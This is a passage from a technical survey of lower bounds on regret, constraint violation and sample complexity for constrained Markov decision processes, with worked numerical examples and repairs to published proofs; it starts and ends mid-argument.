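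The second change has to be so small because, by the tightening lemma, raising the threshold by Δ can lower the reward by Δ/((1−γ)ζ). To lose no more than ε in reward, the algorithm can use a safety margin of only about (1−γ)ζε and must estimate utility more accurately than that. The algorithm takes ζ as an input, but it can first estimate ζ to within a constant factor from about SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) extra samples, or 80,000 here.

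### What an error in the constraint costs

The lower bound shows that this accuracy is necessary. The appendix to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* introduces the idea with a choice between two options. One has reward H and utility b − ζ, and the other has reward 0 and utility b + ζ. The best feasible mixture chooses each option half the time and earns H/2.

Suppose a learner underestimates the utility of the second option by ε′ and knows everything else exactly. To be sure of meeting the constraint, it must choose that option with probability ζ/(2ζ − ε′), or about ½ + ε′/(4ζ), which loses about Hε′/(4ζ) in reward. With H = 20, ζ = 2 and ε′ = 0.1, the loss is about 0.26. If the learner overestimates the utility by 0.1, it chooses the second option too rarely and falls about 0.05 short of the requirement. Relaxed feasibility with ε = 1 would permit this shortfall,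 but strict feasibility does not.

To keep the loss below ε, the learner therefore has to estimate the utility to within about ε′ = εζ/H, ignoring the factor of four. In the running example, ε′ is a tenth of ε. Estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the learner needs a hundred times as many samples as it would to estimate the utility to within ε.

### The hard instance

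The full proof hides this difficulty among SA state-action pairs. From the start state, a binary tree of deterministic moves leads to S + 1 gates, numbered from 0 to S. At each gate the learner chooses between two branches. The safe branch gives no reward and a total utility of b + ζ. The other branch leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a utility of u per step until the process leaves it. After that the learner receives nothing.

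The probability that the process stays in the rewarding state at each step depends on the action. Behind each of the gates 1 to S there are A actions, and each normally has a staying probability of q₀. Gate 0 has only one action, with a slightly higher probability q₁. The first CMDP, M₀, has no exceptions to this. In each of the other SA CMDPs, one action behind one of the gates 1 to S instead has probability q₂, slightly above q₁. The rewards and utilities are the same in all of the CMDPs.

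If an action has probability q of staying in the same state, the expected discounted number of rewarded steps is 1/(1 − γq). Vaswani and colleagues choose the three probabilities so that these numbers are of order 1/(1−γ) but differ by only about ε′ = (1−γ)ζε.

Suppose γ = 0.95, b = 10 and ζ = 2, and ignore the short delay in crossing the tree. An ordinary action, with q₀ = 0.9474, gives 10 steps with reward, and the special action, with q₂ = 0.9484, gives 10.1. If u = 0.8, their utilities are 8 and 8.08, while the safe branch has a utility of 12. A policy that uses only ordinary actions can take the rewarding branch half the time and gets a reward of 5. With the special action, it can take that branch 51.0 percent of the time and gets 5.15.

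Setting u = 0.98 and giving the safe branch a utility of 10.2 shrinks the slack to ζ = 0.2. The special action still adds only 0.1 rewarded steps, but it now raises the reward branch's utility from 9.8 to 9.898, which closes nearly a quarter of the gap to the safe branch. The policy can then take the reward branch 66 percent of the time instead of 50, and its reward rises from 5 to 6.69.

If the required accuracy were 1, a learner in an unconstrained problem could ignore a gain of 0.1. Here the learner has to find it because the special action lets it use the safe branch less. In general, an extra ε′ of utility raises the permitted share of the high-reward branch by about ε′/ζ. Since that branch yields a reward of about 1/(1−γ), the gain in reward is about ε′/((1−γ)ζ) = ε.

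Gate 0 is clearly the best choice in M₀, so a policy that is strictly feasible and ε-optimal there must use gate 0 in most of the episodes that earn reward. Any such policy is more than ε below the optimum in every CMDP with a special action. The algorithm must therefore return a different policy when there is a special action, and it can do so only if its samples distinguish that CMDP from M₀.

Counting the samples shows where each power of 1/(1−γ) comes from. The two probabilities q₀ and q₂ differ by about (1−γ)²ε′, and the variance of a single observation is about 1−γ, because the process nearly always stays. To detect the difference, the algorithm needs about

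(1−γ) / ((1−γ)²ε′)² = 1/((1−γ)³ε′²)

samples of the special action. In the example above, about 46,000 samples reduce the standard error to the size of the difference. Because any of the SA actions might be special, the algorithm needs this many samples of each, times log(1/δ). The total, SA/((1−γ)³ε′²), is the same as in an unconstrained problem with accuracy ε′. Substituting ε′ = (1−γ)ζε adds the factor 1/((1−γ)²ζ²).

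The theorem requires γ to be close enough to 1 that crossing the tree discounts the rewards very little, and δ to be below some constant. It covers ε up to a limit ε₀, which is at most

(1/(1−γ)) · min{1, γ/((1−γ)ζ)}.

Since ζ cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), this cap is between 19 and 20 when γ = 0.95. The statement gives no lower limit for ε₀, but the conditions in the proof suggest that ε can be a constant fraction of the largest possible reward. ζ has no lower limit either. Because the utility per step cannot exceed 1, b + ζ must stay below about 1/(1−γ). The threshold b must also be of order 1/(1−γ), because otherwise u would be small and a longer stay would hardly change the total utility. The theorem leaves this condition on b implicit, but it matters when the threshold is strict in absolute terms.

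### From a returned policy to regret

A learner with low regret and low violation also produces a good policy. If, with probability at least 1 − δ, its regret after K episodes is at most R and its signed violation is at most zero, then with the same probability its average policy is strictly feasible and (R/K)-optimal. Liu and colleagues use the same averaging to turn their upper bound on regret into a bound on the number of episodes needed to find a good policy.

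For a lower bound, the argument runs the other way. Suppose every algorithm needs at least c·SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes to return a strictly feasible, ε-optimal policy, where c is a constant. Setting ε = R/K gives

K ≥ c·SAH⁵K²/(R²ζ²), and therefore R ≥ √c · √(SAH⁵K)/ζ.

Tightening extends this to learners that violate the constraint. If a learner guarantees regret R and a positive amount V of signed violation, running it with the threshold b − V/K removes the violation and raises the regret bound to R + HV/ζ. That sum must be at least of order √(SAH⁵K)/ζ. Multiplying by ζ/H,

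(ζ/H)·R + V ≥ c′·√(SAH³K)

for some constant c′.

Both inequalities follow from published theorems by short derivations, under several assumptions. The guarantees on regret and violation must hold with high probability and over the whole class of CMDPs, including those with a slightly stricter threshold. The ratio R/K must be within the range of ε that the sample-complexity bound covers. V/K must be at most ζ/2, so that the slack after tightening is still of order ζ. The tightened algorithm has to know V, K and ζ, but the lower bound still applies because it covers every algorithm, including those with these numbers built in. All the CMDPs in the hard instance have the same ζ, so knowing it does not help the learner find the special action.

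In the running example, √(SAH³K) is about 566,000 and H/ζ is 10. Ignoring constants, the joint bound is

0.1·R + V ≥ 566,000.

A learner with zero violation would incur regret of at least 5.66 million, more than a quarter of the 20 million available. A learner with regret of 566,000, the unconstrained rate, would incur a violation of at least about 509,000. Each unit of permitted violation lowers the bound on regret by 10. With ζ fixed, regret and violation both grow like √K at every point on this line, so choosing a different point changes only the constant factors.

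### The disputed factor of H

All of this assumes that strict feasibility needs SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes. Liu and colleagues state that the discounted lower bound "translates to" this number, and support it by pointing out that a generative model can simulate online episodes. But the discounted bound counts samples. Replacing 1/(1−γ) by H gives SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) samples, and simulating one episode uses about H of them. An online algorithm that needed n episodes would give a generative-model algorithm with about nH samples, so the argument only proves that

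n ≥ SAH⁴/(ε²ζ²), up to constants and logarithms.

Replacing 1/(1−γ) with H is itself reasonable, because we can truncate the discounted process after a logarithmic multiple of 1/(1−γ) steps and build the discount into the rewards and utilities, which may change from step to step.

Another factor of H could come from letting transitions change from step to step, as it does in ordinary MDPs. For finite episodes, *Towards Tight Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Average-reward MDPs* (2021) lists a lower bound of SAH³/ε² samples, obtained by reduction from the discounted case. Each episode has H samples, so this equals SAH²/ε² episodes, the rate that Domingues and colleagues give when transitions are the same at every step. They prove a lower bound of SAH³/ε² episodes when transitions may change between steps.

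The same factor appears in upper bounds. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a bound of SAH⁴/ε² samples for time-inhomogeneous problems with a generative model, and multiplies earlier time-homogeneous results by H to compare them with its own. According to *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this factor is unavoidable in time-inhomogeneous problems.

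| Requirement | Transitions | Samples | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | same at every step | SAH³/ε² | SAH²/ε² |
| No constraint | may change | SAH⁴/ε² | SAH³/ε² |
| Strict feasibility | same at every step | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | SAH⁴/(ε²ζ²) |
| Strict feasibility | may change | SAH⁶/(ε²ζ²) | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |

The discounted instance has the same transitions at every step, so it supports the third row. Liu and colleagues study the class in the fourth row. The number of episodes they give is what one would expect for that class, but it does not follow from the theorem they cite. No published construction for CMDPs appears to supply the missing factor.

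If only the third row were available, the joint bound would be (ζ/H)·R + V ≥ c′·√(SAH²K). In the running example, the right side is about 126,000 before constants, so a learner with zero violation would have regret of at least 1.26 million instead of 5.66 million.

### A construction with changing transitions

We can recover the missing factor by adding a safe branch to the hidden-combination MDP. The following derivation uses the lower bound of Domingues and colleagues but is not a published theorem.

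In that MDP, the learner picks one of 96 combinations of departure step, leaf and action, and then spends the last 12 steps in a good or a bad state. One combination leads to the good state with probability ½ + θ, and the others do so with probability ½. (The letter θ replaces the earlier ε, which now stands for accuracy.) Let both states give a reward of 1 in each of those 12 steps, and let the bad state also cost 1 per step. The total reward is then always 12, and the average cost is 6 − 12θ with the right combination and 6 with any other. If the threshold b is 6 − 12θ, only the right combination meets it.

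Now let the learner choose, at the first step, to go to one of the spare states for the rest of the episode. This safe branch has reward 0 and cost b − 2, so ζ = 2. The best policy always uses the right combination and earns 12. In each episode, a learner that has not found that combination can either use a wrong one, which exceeds the threshold by 12θ, or take the safe branch, which stays 2 below the threshold but earns 12 less than the best policy.

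Let J be the number of episodes in the safe branch and N the number with the right combination, each counted by the probabilities in the policies played. Then

R = 12·J

V = 12θ·(K − J − N) − 2·J

where R and V are the regret and the signed violation in a given run. Eliminating J gives

V + ((2 + 12θ)/12)·R = 12θ·(K − N).

The right side is exactly the regret in the original hidden-combination problem. The safe branch gives no information about the right combination, so the earlier lower bound still applies. With θ = 0.0034, the expected value of the right side is at least about 20,400 for one of the 96 positions. For every learner there is therefore an instance with

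E[V] + 0.17·E[R] ≥ 20,400.

If expected violation is at most zero, expected regret is at least about 120,000, six times what the same construction gives without a constraint. With ζ = 0.2 instead of 2, the coefficient falls from 0.17 to 0.02 and the lower bound on regret rises to about a million. These numbers are far below the 5.66 million above because they include the constants.

For general H, the 12 paying steps become a number proportional to H, and the right side is of order √(SAH³K). This gives the joint bound with the larger power of H,

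(ζ/H)·E[R] + E[V] ≥ c′·√(SAH³K),

provided that K is at least of order H³SA/ζ², or 80,000 in the running example. Below that, 12θ is larger than ζ and the slack no longer determines the coefficient. A learner with zero violation then has regret proportional to K, as in the earlier calculation with vanishing slack. The construction also needs b to be of order H, just as the discounted instance needs b to be of order 1/(1−γ), and it inherits the conditions on the depth of the tree.

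The same instance also gives the number of episodes needed to return a policy. Apply the identity to a single policy that is strictly feasible and ε-optimal, and let n be the probability with which it uses the right combination. Then

12θ·(1 − n) ≤ ((ζ + 12θ)/12)·ε.

With ε = 1, ζ = 2 and θ = 0.056, the right side is 0.22 and n must be at least two thirds. In general, a θ of order ζε/H² is large enough to force n above one half, so returning such a policy amounts to finding the right combination. Finding it among order HSA combinations takes order HSA/θ² episodes, and substituting for θ gives SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²). The proof technique of Domingues and colleagues covers algorithms that return randomised policies, which a CMDP needs. If this derivation holds, Liu and colleagues' figure is therefore right for their class, although the discounted theorem does not prove it. Removing the waiting state makes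 the transitions the same at every step and gives H⁴ instead of H⁵.

Setting H and S to 1 in √(SAH⁵K)/ζ gives √(AK)/ζ. For learners that are safe in every episode, Zuo and Stradi prove a bound with a term of order √K/ζ on a one-step problem with three actions. The two expressions depend on K and ζ in the same way, but this is only a partial check because the problem fixes S, A and H.

### Violation bounded only in expectation

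Converting from sample complexity to regret requires a bound on violation that holds with high probability. If the violation is at most zero only in expectation, the average policy from a particular run can still break the constraint.

The stopping rule for the four-state example, which switches actions once the learner has collected the required utility, shows how large the difference can be. Its expected signed violation is below zero, but the violation has a standard deviation of about 3,170 between runs, so the average policy's utility is typically off by about 0.003 per episode. In roughly half of all runs the utility is too low, and the rule fails the test of strict feasibility. A sample-complexity bound for algorithms that pass the test with probability 1 − δ therefore implies nothing about the rule's regret.

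The rule could make its average policy feasible in nearly every run by aiming for more utility than the constraint requires. A reserve of three standard deviations would be about 9,500 units of utility, which adds about 12,700 to the regret at 1.33 units of reward per unit of utility. The reserve has to grow like √K, and so does the regret it adds, which the rule avoids when the guarantee only has to hold in expectation.

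The direct construction avoids this problem because its identity is linear in R and V and holds in every run, so it still holds after averaging over runs. It is consistent with the stopping rule because the learner can make different errors in the two instances. In the four-state example, the optimal policy mixes both actions, so the learner can only get their proportion wrong, and using one action too often in some runs cancels using it too rarely in others. In the hidden-combination instance, the optimal policy never uses the wrong combinations or the safe branch. Each use of either adds to the left side of the identity, and later episodes cannot offset it.

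## Lower bounds when every episode or every step must be safe

A learner that must be safe in every episode cannot offset an early violation later, so while it is unsure of a cost it has to assume the highest plausible value and give up some reward. The Slater margin ζ determines how much reward it gives up over a long run. The baseline margin d also affects this loss, but mostly at the start.

### An action at the threshold

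*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* proves that any learner whose positive violation grows more slowly than √K has regret of at least order √K/ζ on some instance. The bound applies both to learners that are safe in every episode and to learners that start without a safe policy and keep their total positive violation below a constant.

The proof uses a CMDP with one state, one step and two actions, and a threshold of b = ½. The safe action earns nothing and costs ½ − ζ on average. The rewarding action earns ½, and its average cost is exactly ½ in a cheap world and ½ + ε in a costly one. In the cheap world, the best policy always takes the rewarding action. In the costly world, a policy that takes the safe action with probability q has an expected cost of

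½ + ε − (ε + ζ)·q,

so it is safe only if q is at least ε/(ε + ζ).

The paper sets ε to √2/(4√K), which is about 0.00035 for a million episodes. With ζ = 0.1, a learner that is safe in the higher-cost world takes the safe action about 3,520 times. If it does the same in the lower-cost world, it loses ½ in each of those episodes, for a regret of about 1,760. With ζ = 0.01, it needs the safe action about 34,100 times, and its regret would be about 17,100. The regret is larger because each use of the safe action offsets only a tenth as much of the rewarding action's excess cost, which hasn't changed.

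The learner cannot avoid this loss by working out which world it is in. Each observation of the rewarding action's cost gives about 2ε² nats of information, which adds up to 0.25 nats over the whole run. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs by at most 0.35 between the two worlds. A learner that takes the safe action 3,520 times with probability 0.99 in the higher-cost world therefore does so with probability at least 0.63 in the lower-cost world. The paper gives a slightly higher probability because it uses half the correct divergence, an error that affects the constants but not the rate.

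Another step of the printed proof needs a small repair. It infers from a low total violation that q is close to ε/(ε + ζ) in every episode, although a learner could break the constraint badly in a few episodes and still have a low total. Adding up the whole run avoids the problem. Let N be the sum of the learner's q over all episodes. Its signed violation in the costly world is Kε − (ε + ζ)N, so if its violation is at most V, then

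N ≥ (Kε − V)/(ε + ζ).

The learner's regret in the low-cost world is N/2. Kε is about 354 and grows like √K, so if V grows more slowly than √K, the regret is still of order √K/ζ. The repaired argument uses only the signed total, so the bound also applies to learners with low signed violation, provided the limit on violation holds with high probability.

The formula also shows why the theorem needs its condition on violation. A learner that accepts a violation of 354 can take the rewarding action in every episode and so have no regret in the cheap world. Each unit of violation reduces regret by about 5, the optimal Lagrange multiplier in the costly world.

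The stopping rule from the four-state example does not avoid the bound, even if violation has to be low only in expectation. Suppose the learner takes the rewarding action until the remaining episodes are just enough to offset any excess in the observed cost, and then switches to the safe action. In the cheap world, the observed excess is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 500. The learner has to offset a positive excess, but it cannot turn a negative one into extra reward because it is already taking the best action. The average amount to offset is about 200 units of cost, which takes 2,000 safe episodes at ζ = 0.1 and gives a regret of about 1,000. This rough calculation again gives regret of order √K/ζ.

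### Exploring on a small margin

The two-action example leaves out the baseline policy. Zuo and Stradi add it and prove that a learner that is safe in every episode has regret of at least order

√K/ζ + 1/(dζ)

on some instance. Their theorem requires d ≤ ζ ≤ 1/8, at least 1/(dζ) episodes, and a failure probability δ of at most 1/16. It applies to learners that are safe on every instance with the given margins, and the bound on regret holds with probability at least ¾ − 2δ.

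The proof uses a separate pair of instances for each of the two terms. Every instance has one step, a threshold of ½, and a baseline that always takes an action with a fixed, known cost of ½ − d. Two other actions have costs of 0 or 1 at random, with averages the learner does not know. The pair for the √K/ζ term is as follows, with losses converted to rewards.

| Action | Reward | Average cost, costly world | Average cost, cheap world |
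|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | ½ | ½ − d | ½ − d |
| Rewarding | 1 | ½ + ε | ½ |
| Safest | ½ | ½ − ζ | ½ − ζ |

The baseline earns as much as the safest action but offsets less cost, so it does not help the learner. The same argument as before, now with ε = 1/(8√K), gives a regret of at least √K/(32ζ). With a million episodes and ζ = 0.1, that is about 310.

For the 1/(dζ) term, two actions exchange their costs. Call them left and right.

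| Action | Reward | Average cost if left is safe | Average cost if right is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | ½ − d | ½ − d |
| Left | 1 | ½ − ζ | ½ + 2ζ |
| Right | 1 | ½ + 2ζ | ½ − ζ |

In each world, one action earns the highest possible reward and is also the safest, so a learner that knew which one it was would have no regret. The other action exceeds the threshold by 2ζ, and the baseline earns no reward.

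Until the learner has evidence, its policy has to be safe in both worlds. Let p be the total probability it gives to left and right. The expected costs of its policy in the two worlds add up to

1 − 2d + (ζ + 2d)·p.

If the policy is safe in both, this sum is at most 1, and therefore

p ≤ 2d/(ζ + 2d).

With d = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1, the limit is 1/6. The learner reaches it by taking left and right with probability 1/12 each and the baseline otherwise. Testing only one of the two actions is worse, because the learner could then take that action with probability at most about 0.048.

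The baseline has the same cost in both worlds, so playing it gives the learner no evidence. Left costs 1 with probability 0.4 in one world and 0.7 in the other, so one observation of it provides about 0.19 nats of information. An observation of right provides the same amount. An episode therefore provides at most about 0.19/6 ≈ 0.031 nats.

In general, p is at most of order d/ζ, and one observation provides order ζ² nats because the two possible costs differ by 3ζ. The information per episode is of order

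(d/ζ) × ζ² = dζ,

and collecting a fixed amount of evidence takes order 1/(dζ) episodes. A larger ζ makes a wrong guess more expensive, so the learner can test less often. But each test tells it much more, and the second effect is stronger.

The learner cannot speed this up by testing more often, because any policy outside the common safe range breaks the constraint in at least one of the two worlds. Zuo and Stradi therefore compare the worlds only until the learner first chooses such a policy, or up to episode n = ⌈1/(768dζ)⌉ if that comes first. Before that point the learner has collected less than 1/8 nat of information, so by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any event differs by at most ¼ between the worlds.

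Suppose left is the safe action. The probability that any of the learner's first n policies is unsafe is at most δ. The probability that any of them would be unsafe if right were the safe action is at most δ + ¼, since the limit in that other world is δ. So with probability at least ¾ − 2δ, all n policies are safe in both worlds. Each of them then loses at least 2/3 of a unit of reward, because we assume d ≤ ζ/4 for this pair of worlds, which makes p at most 1/3.

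### The length of the wait

The value of 1/(dζ) is 1,000 when d = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1, but the proof's waiting time n is only 2 episodes, which guarantees a regret of little more than 1. The theorem shows how the wait scales, but its constants are too small to be of much use at these values.

A rough calculation with the exact divergences gives a more realistic number. If the learner may be wrong with probability 0.05 in each world and always leaves the common safe range eventually, it must collect at least 2.65 nats on average before leaving, which is the divergence between a coin with probability 0.95 and one with probability 0.05. At 0.031 nats per episode, this takes at least 85 episodes on average, during which the learner loses about 70 units of reward. If d is 0.0001 instead, p is at most 0.002 and the wait is at least about 7,100 episodes, compared with the 131 that the theorem guarantees.

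Relaxing the safety requirement slightly makes most of this wait unnecessary. Suppose the learner tosses a fair coin in each episode to choose between left and right. Its expected cost is then 0.55 in either world, so it violates the constraint by 0.05 per episode. It still earns the full reward, and it gains 0.19 nats per episode, so after about 14 episodes it has 2.65 nats, whatever d is. Its total violation is 0.7. If the constraint applied only to the signed total, seven episodes with the correct action would cancel that violation. With d = 0.0001, the learner therefore gives up about 7,000 units of reward to avoid a violation of less than one unit. The 1/(dζ) term depends on the requirement that every episode be safe. Unlike the √K/ζ term, it does not apply to learners that may violate the constraint by even a small constant amount.

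The two terms are equal when d = 1/√K, which is 0.001 for a million episodes. At d = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1, the √K/ζ term dominates, since it is 10,000 before constants and the other term is 1,000. With the same K and ζ, the condition K ≥ 1/(dζ) requires d to be at least 0.00001, so the baseline margin determines the rate only when d is between 0.00001 and 0.001. Below that range, by the same argument, the learner waits for a constant fraction of the run and its regret is proportional to K. If d and ζ stay fixed while K grows, the wait adds only a fixed amount of regret, and total regret grows like √K/ζ. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm MA-OPS matches how both terms depend on K, d and ζ, up to logarithmic factors.

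Each pair of instances gives a lower bound for only one term of the sum. Zuo and Stradi use the first pair when d is at least 1/(2√K) and the second pair otherwise. The chosen pair's term is always at least a third of the sum, so the bound loses only a constant factor.

### The earlier bandit bound

Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, had already shown that a small baseline margin has a cost. They study bandits in which the learner knows one safe action, and the expected cost of its policy must be below the threshold in every round. In the notation used here, they prove that no algorithm can have regret better than order

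max( √(AK), 1/d² ).

The second term seems to conflict with MA-OPS. With d = 0.0001, ζ = 0.1 and a billion episodes, 1/d² is 100 million, but √K/ζ + 1/(dζ) is only about 416,000. Logarithmic factors are not enough to explain the difference.

The two results are compatible because the bandit bound does not hold separately for every value of ζ. Zuo and Stradi report that a 2025 paper by Pacchiano and co-authors, which has a bound of the same kind, uses a construction with d = ζ for the inverse-square term, so the baseline is as safe as any policy can be. Replacing ζ by d in 1/(dζ) gives 1/d². The information argument gives the same result, because the learner can test unknown actions with constant probability but each observation provides only order d² nats. Such an instance cannot show whether the difficulty comes from a poor baseline or from a problem with little slack.

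The simulations by Pacchiano and colleagues have the same limitation. They use four actions, and the known safe action has cost 0, so no policy can have a lower cost. Lowering the threshold increased regret, but d and ζ both equaled the threshold throughout.

The 2025 bound also multiplies 1/d² by one minus the baseline's average reward, because a learner loses little by waiting if its baseline is nearly optimal. In Zuo and Stradi's exchange of costs, the baseline earns 0, so waiting loses as much reward as possible.

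When d = ζ, the √K/ζ term makes the inverse-square term unnecessary, since √K/ζ is at least 1/ζ² once K reaches 1/ζ². It can also be much larger than the earlier bound. With four actions, d = ζ = 0.01 and ten billion episodes, the maximum above is 200,000, while √K/ζ is 10 million. Pacchiano and colleagues prove an upper bound for their own algorithm of √(AK)/d up to logarithmic factors, which is 20 million here. Most of the gap between their two bounds was therefore due to the lower bound being too small.

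### Fixed rewards and longer episodes

Both papers on CMDPs allow adversarial losses, but none of the constructions above needs them. The rewards are the same in every episode and in both worlds of each pair, so the learner could know them in advance and would only have to learn about the costs. The bounds therefore also apply to ordinary CMDPs with fixed rewards.

Zuo and Stradi's theorem uses one step, one constraint and three actions, so it doesn't show how regret grows with H, S or A. A short derivation that is not in their paper recovers some dependence on H. Let the action at the first step determine the rest of the episode. For left, right and the other uncertain actions, a single coin toss decides whether the remaining H − 1 steps all have cost 1 or all have cost 0. Under the baseline, every remaining step has the same known cost. Each of these steps also gives the reward of the chosen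 action.

Rewards, costs and margins are now H − 1 times larger, but the learner still sees only one coin toss per episode. Dividing the margins by H − 1 in the original bound, and multiplying the regret by H − 1, gives a lower bound of order

H²√K/ζ + H³/(dζ),

for ζ up to (H − 1)/8 and K of at least (H − 1)²/(dζ). With H = 20, ζ = 2, d = 0.2 and a million episodes, the terms are 200,000 and 20,000 before constants.

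This bound still does not include S or A. For the term that grows with K, the hidden-combination MDP with a safe branch gives √(SAH⁵K)/ζ, which is larger by a factor of √(HSA), or about 28 in the running example. This result also applies to learners that are safe in every episode, because their signed violation is never positive and the safe branch can serve as the baseline. That baseline has the full margin ζ, so the construction adds nothing to the 1/(dζ) term.

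### Safety at every step

Under step-wise safety, a feasible policy must never enter a state whose cost exceeds τ. Violation is the total excess over τ across the states the learner visits. Xiong and colleagues write T for the total number of steps, HK, which is 20 million in the running example.

One of their theorems bounds violation from below. If a learner has an expected regret of at most HK/24 on every MDP, then on some MDP its expected violation is at least of order

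√(ST) = √(HSK),

or about 14,100 in the running example, before constants. The condition on regret is weak, since HK/24 is about 833,000 here and grows linearly with K. It holds for every learner with a sublinear regret guarantee once K is large enough. Without some such condition, a learner could always take a known safe option. Read the other way round, the theorem states that a learner with violation below this rate on every MDP must lose more than a 24th of the maximum reward on at least one.

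This sketch, which is not the published proof, shows where the rate comes from. Suppose ten states each give a reward of 1 per step. Each episode starts the learner at the entrance to one of them, chosen at random. The learner can enter and stay for the rest of the episode, or it can go to a state that it knows is safe but that gives no reward. The cost of each rewarding state is either τ, in which case the best policy enters, or τ + ε, in which case a feasible policy must never enter.

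If the learner always enters the rewarding states, it gets about 2 million noisy cost readings from each. With noise of standard deviation 1, the average of these readings is accurate to about 0.0007. If ε is also 0.0007, the learner cannot reliably tell the safe states from the unsafe ones. It must either stay out of many safe states, losing nearly a whole episode's reward each time, or spend a constant fraction of its 20 million steps in unsafe states. A learner with low regret must do the second, so its violation is a constant fraction of 0.0007 × 20 million, which is about 14,000. In general, ε is √(S/T), so the violation over T steps is of order √(ST).

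Under an episode constraint, if a policy may exceed the threshold by 0.0007, the learner can mix in a small share of a safe policy and lose little reward. Mixing does not help with step-wise safety, because any chance of entering an unsafe state makes a policy infeasible. The learner may then have to give up a reward of 1 to avoid an excess of 0.0007. The learner in the sketch has this problem even though it knows a safe policy.

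The sketch relies on an ε that shrinks as K grows. If every unsafe state exceeds τ by at least a fixed amount, the learner can identify them after a limited number of visits. For that case, Xiong and colleagues prove a bound on their algorithm's violation that does not grow with K, up to logarithmic factors.

Their other theorem bounds regret from below. For every α between 0 and 1, there is a set of MDPs with two properties. If we ignore the constraint, a single algorithm has regret of at most order T^((1−α)/2) on all of them, up to logarithmic factors. But any learner with expected violation of at most order T^(1−α) has regret of at least order

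√(HST) = H√(SK)

on one of them. With α = ½ and the running numbers, the unconstrained regret is about 67, the permitted violation about 4,500 and the constrained regret about 63,200, all before constants.

The MDP in this lower bound would be easy if the learner did not have to avoid the unsafe states, unlike the MDP in the unconstrained lower bound, which is hard even without that requirement.

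Another sketch, again not the published proof, explains the exponents. It adds one unsafe option to a hard problem made up of safe options. The unsafe option's reward is higher than that of any safe one by a small gap g = T^(−(1−α)/2). For α = ½, g is about 0.015. A learner that ignores safety soon finds the unsafe option, with a regret of about 1/g = 67. A learner that respects the constraint has to find the best safe option instead. The safe options' rewards differ only by order 1/√T, so its regret there is of order √T.

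The constrained learner could try to offset this regret by sometimes using the unsafe option. If each use exceeds τ by a constant amount, the limit on violation allows about 4,500 uses, each gaining 0.015, for a total gain of only about 67. In general, the total gain is of order T^((1−α)/2), which grows more slowly than √T for every α above 0.

If a learner's regret and violation both grow more slowly than T^α for some α < 1, both theorems apply once K is large. The learner then has violation of at least order √(HSK) on some MDP and regret of at least order H√(SK) on some possibly different MDP, so the theorems do not give a joint bound on a single MDP. Neither rate depends on A.

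## Which algorithms reach the lower bounds

For signed violation, one algorithm reaches the lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. For positive violation and for safety in every episode, the best algorithms have regret of order √K, which matches the lower bounds in K, but their regret bounds contain larger powers of S and H than the lower bounds do. The bounds below omit constants and logarithms unless stated otherwise.

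### Signed violation

Zhou and colleagues list bounds of order H²√(S³AK) on the regret and signed violation of the two multiplier methods from Efroni and colleagues (2020). In the running example, that is 25 million, about 45 times the lower bound of 566,000.

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues closes this gap. It estimates the transition probabilities and is given the rewards and costs in advance. Having the rewards and costs does not make the lower bounds easier to beat, because the hidden-combination instances differ only in their transitions. Before planning, the algorithm adds a bonus to every reward and subtracts a bonus from every cost. The bonuses are large for actions the learner has rarely tried, so the planner is more likely to choose them.

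The planner runs the multiplier update described earlier on the estimated model, without playing any episodes. After m updates, the learner plays one of the m resulting policies, chosen at random. In the careful-and-bold example, the planner would still switch between the two policies, but the learner would play roughly the 50-50 mixture in every episode. Liu and colleagues bound only the signed total violation. Since the algorithm does not rely on safe episodes to offset risky ones, its positive violation may also be small, but they do not prove this.

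### Why earlier analyses lost a factor of √S

The main error in the analysis is a sum over next states,

Σ (P̂(s′) − P(s′))·V̂(s′),

where P̂ is the estimated transition distribution, P is the true one, and V̂ is the estimated value of continuing from s′. If V̂ were a fixed function, this would be the error of an average of n bounded observations, which is of order H/√n. But V̂ comes from the same data as P̂, so errors in the probabilities might coincide with large values of V̂. Earlier analyses of CMDPs covered that case by adding up the absolute errors in all S probabilities and multiplying by H, which gives order H√(S/n).

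With ten equally likely next states and 1,250 observations, the absolute errors add up to about 0.07 on average. If V̂ takes values between 0 and 20, this bound is therefore about 1.4, while the standard error for a fixed V̂ is at most 0.28.

Azar, Osband and Munos avoid the loss in ordinary MDPs by using the fact that the optimal policy is also optimal from every later state. This can fail in a CMDP, where the best policy may give up reward late in the episode to save cost. Zhang and colleagues instead use the order of the calculation. Planning runs backwards from the last step, so the V̂ used at each step depends only on data from later steps. It is therefore independent of the errors in that step's P̂ once we fix how many observations each estimate uses. These counts are random, so the proof has to cover every possible record of them. If the estimates changed after every episode, the number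 of possible records would be exponential in K.

Doubling updates avoid this by having the learner re-estimate the transition distribution for a step, state and action only when its total number of visits to that combination has doubled, using only the data since the previous update. The visit count for each of the 800 combinations can double about 20 times in a million episodes, so the model changes at most about 16,000 times. The logarithm of the number of possible records is then of order HSA, up to logarithmic factors, instead of K.

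A constraint creates a further difficulty because a planner that solves the constrained problem directly uses the estimated cost of the whole episode, so its choices at late steps depend on the estimates for early ones. With a fixed Lagrange multiplier, planning is ordinary backward induction, and the early estimates can affect the late steps only through the choice of multiplier. Liu and colleagues therefore round the multiplier to a grid 0, ε₁, 2ε₁, …, U. The proof can then treat each multiplier on the grid as fixed and add up the failure probabilities, so the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of grid points.

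### Choosing the threshold

If the planner uses the relaxed threshold b + τ, the analysis bounds regret by

√(SAH³K) + ε₁HK√m + UHK/√m

and violation by

√(SAH³K) + K·(ε₁H√m + UH/√m)/(U − H/τ) + Kτ.

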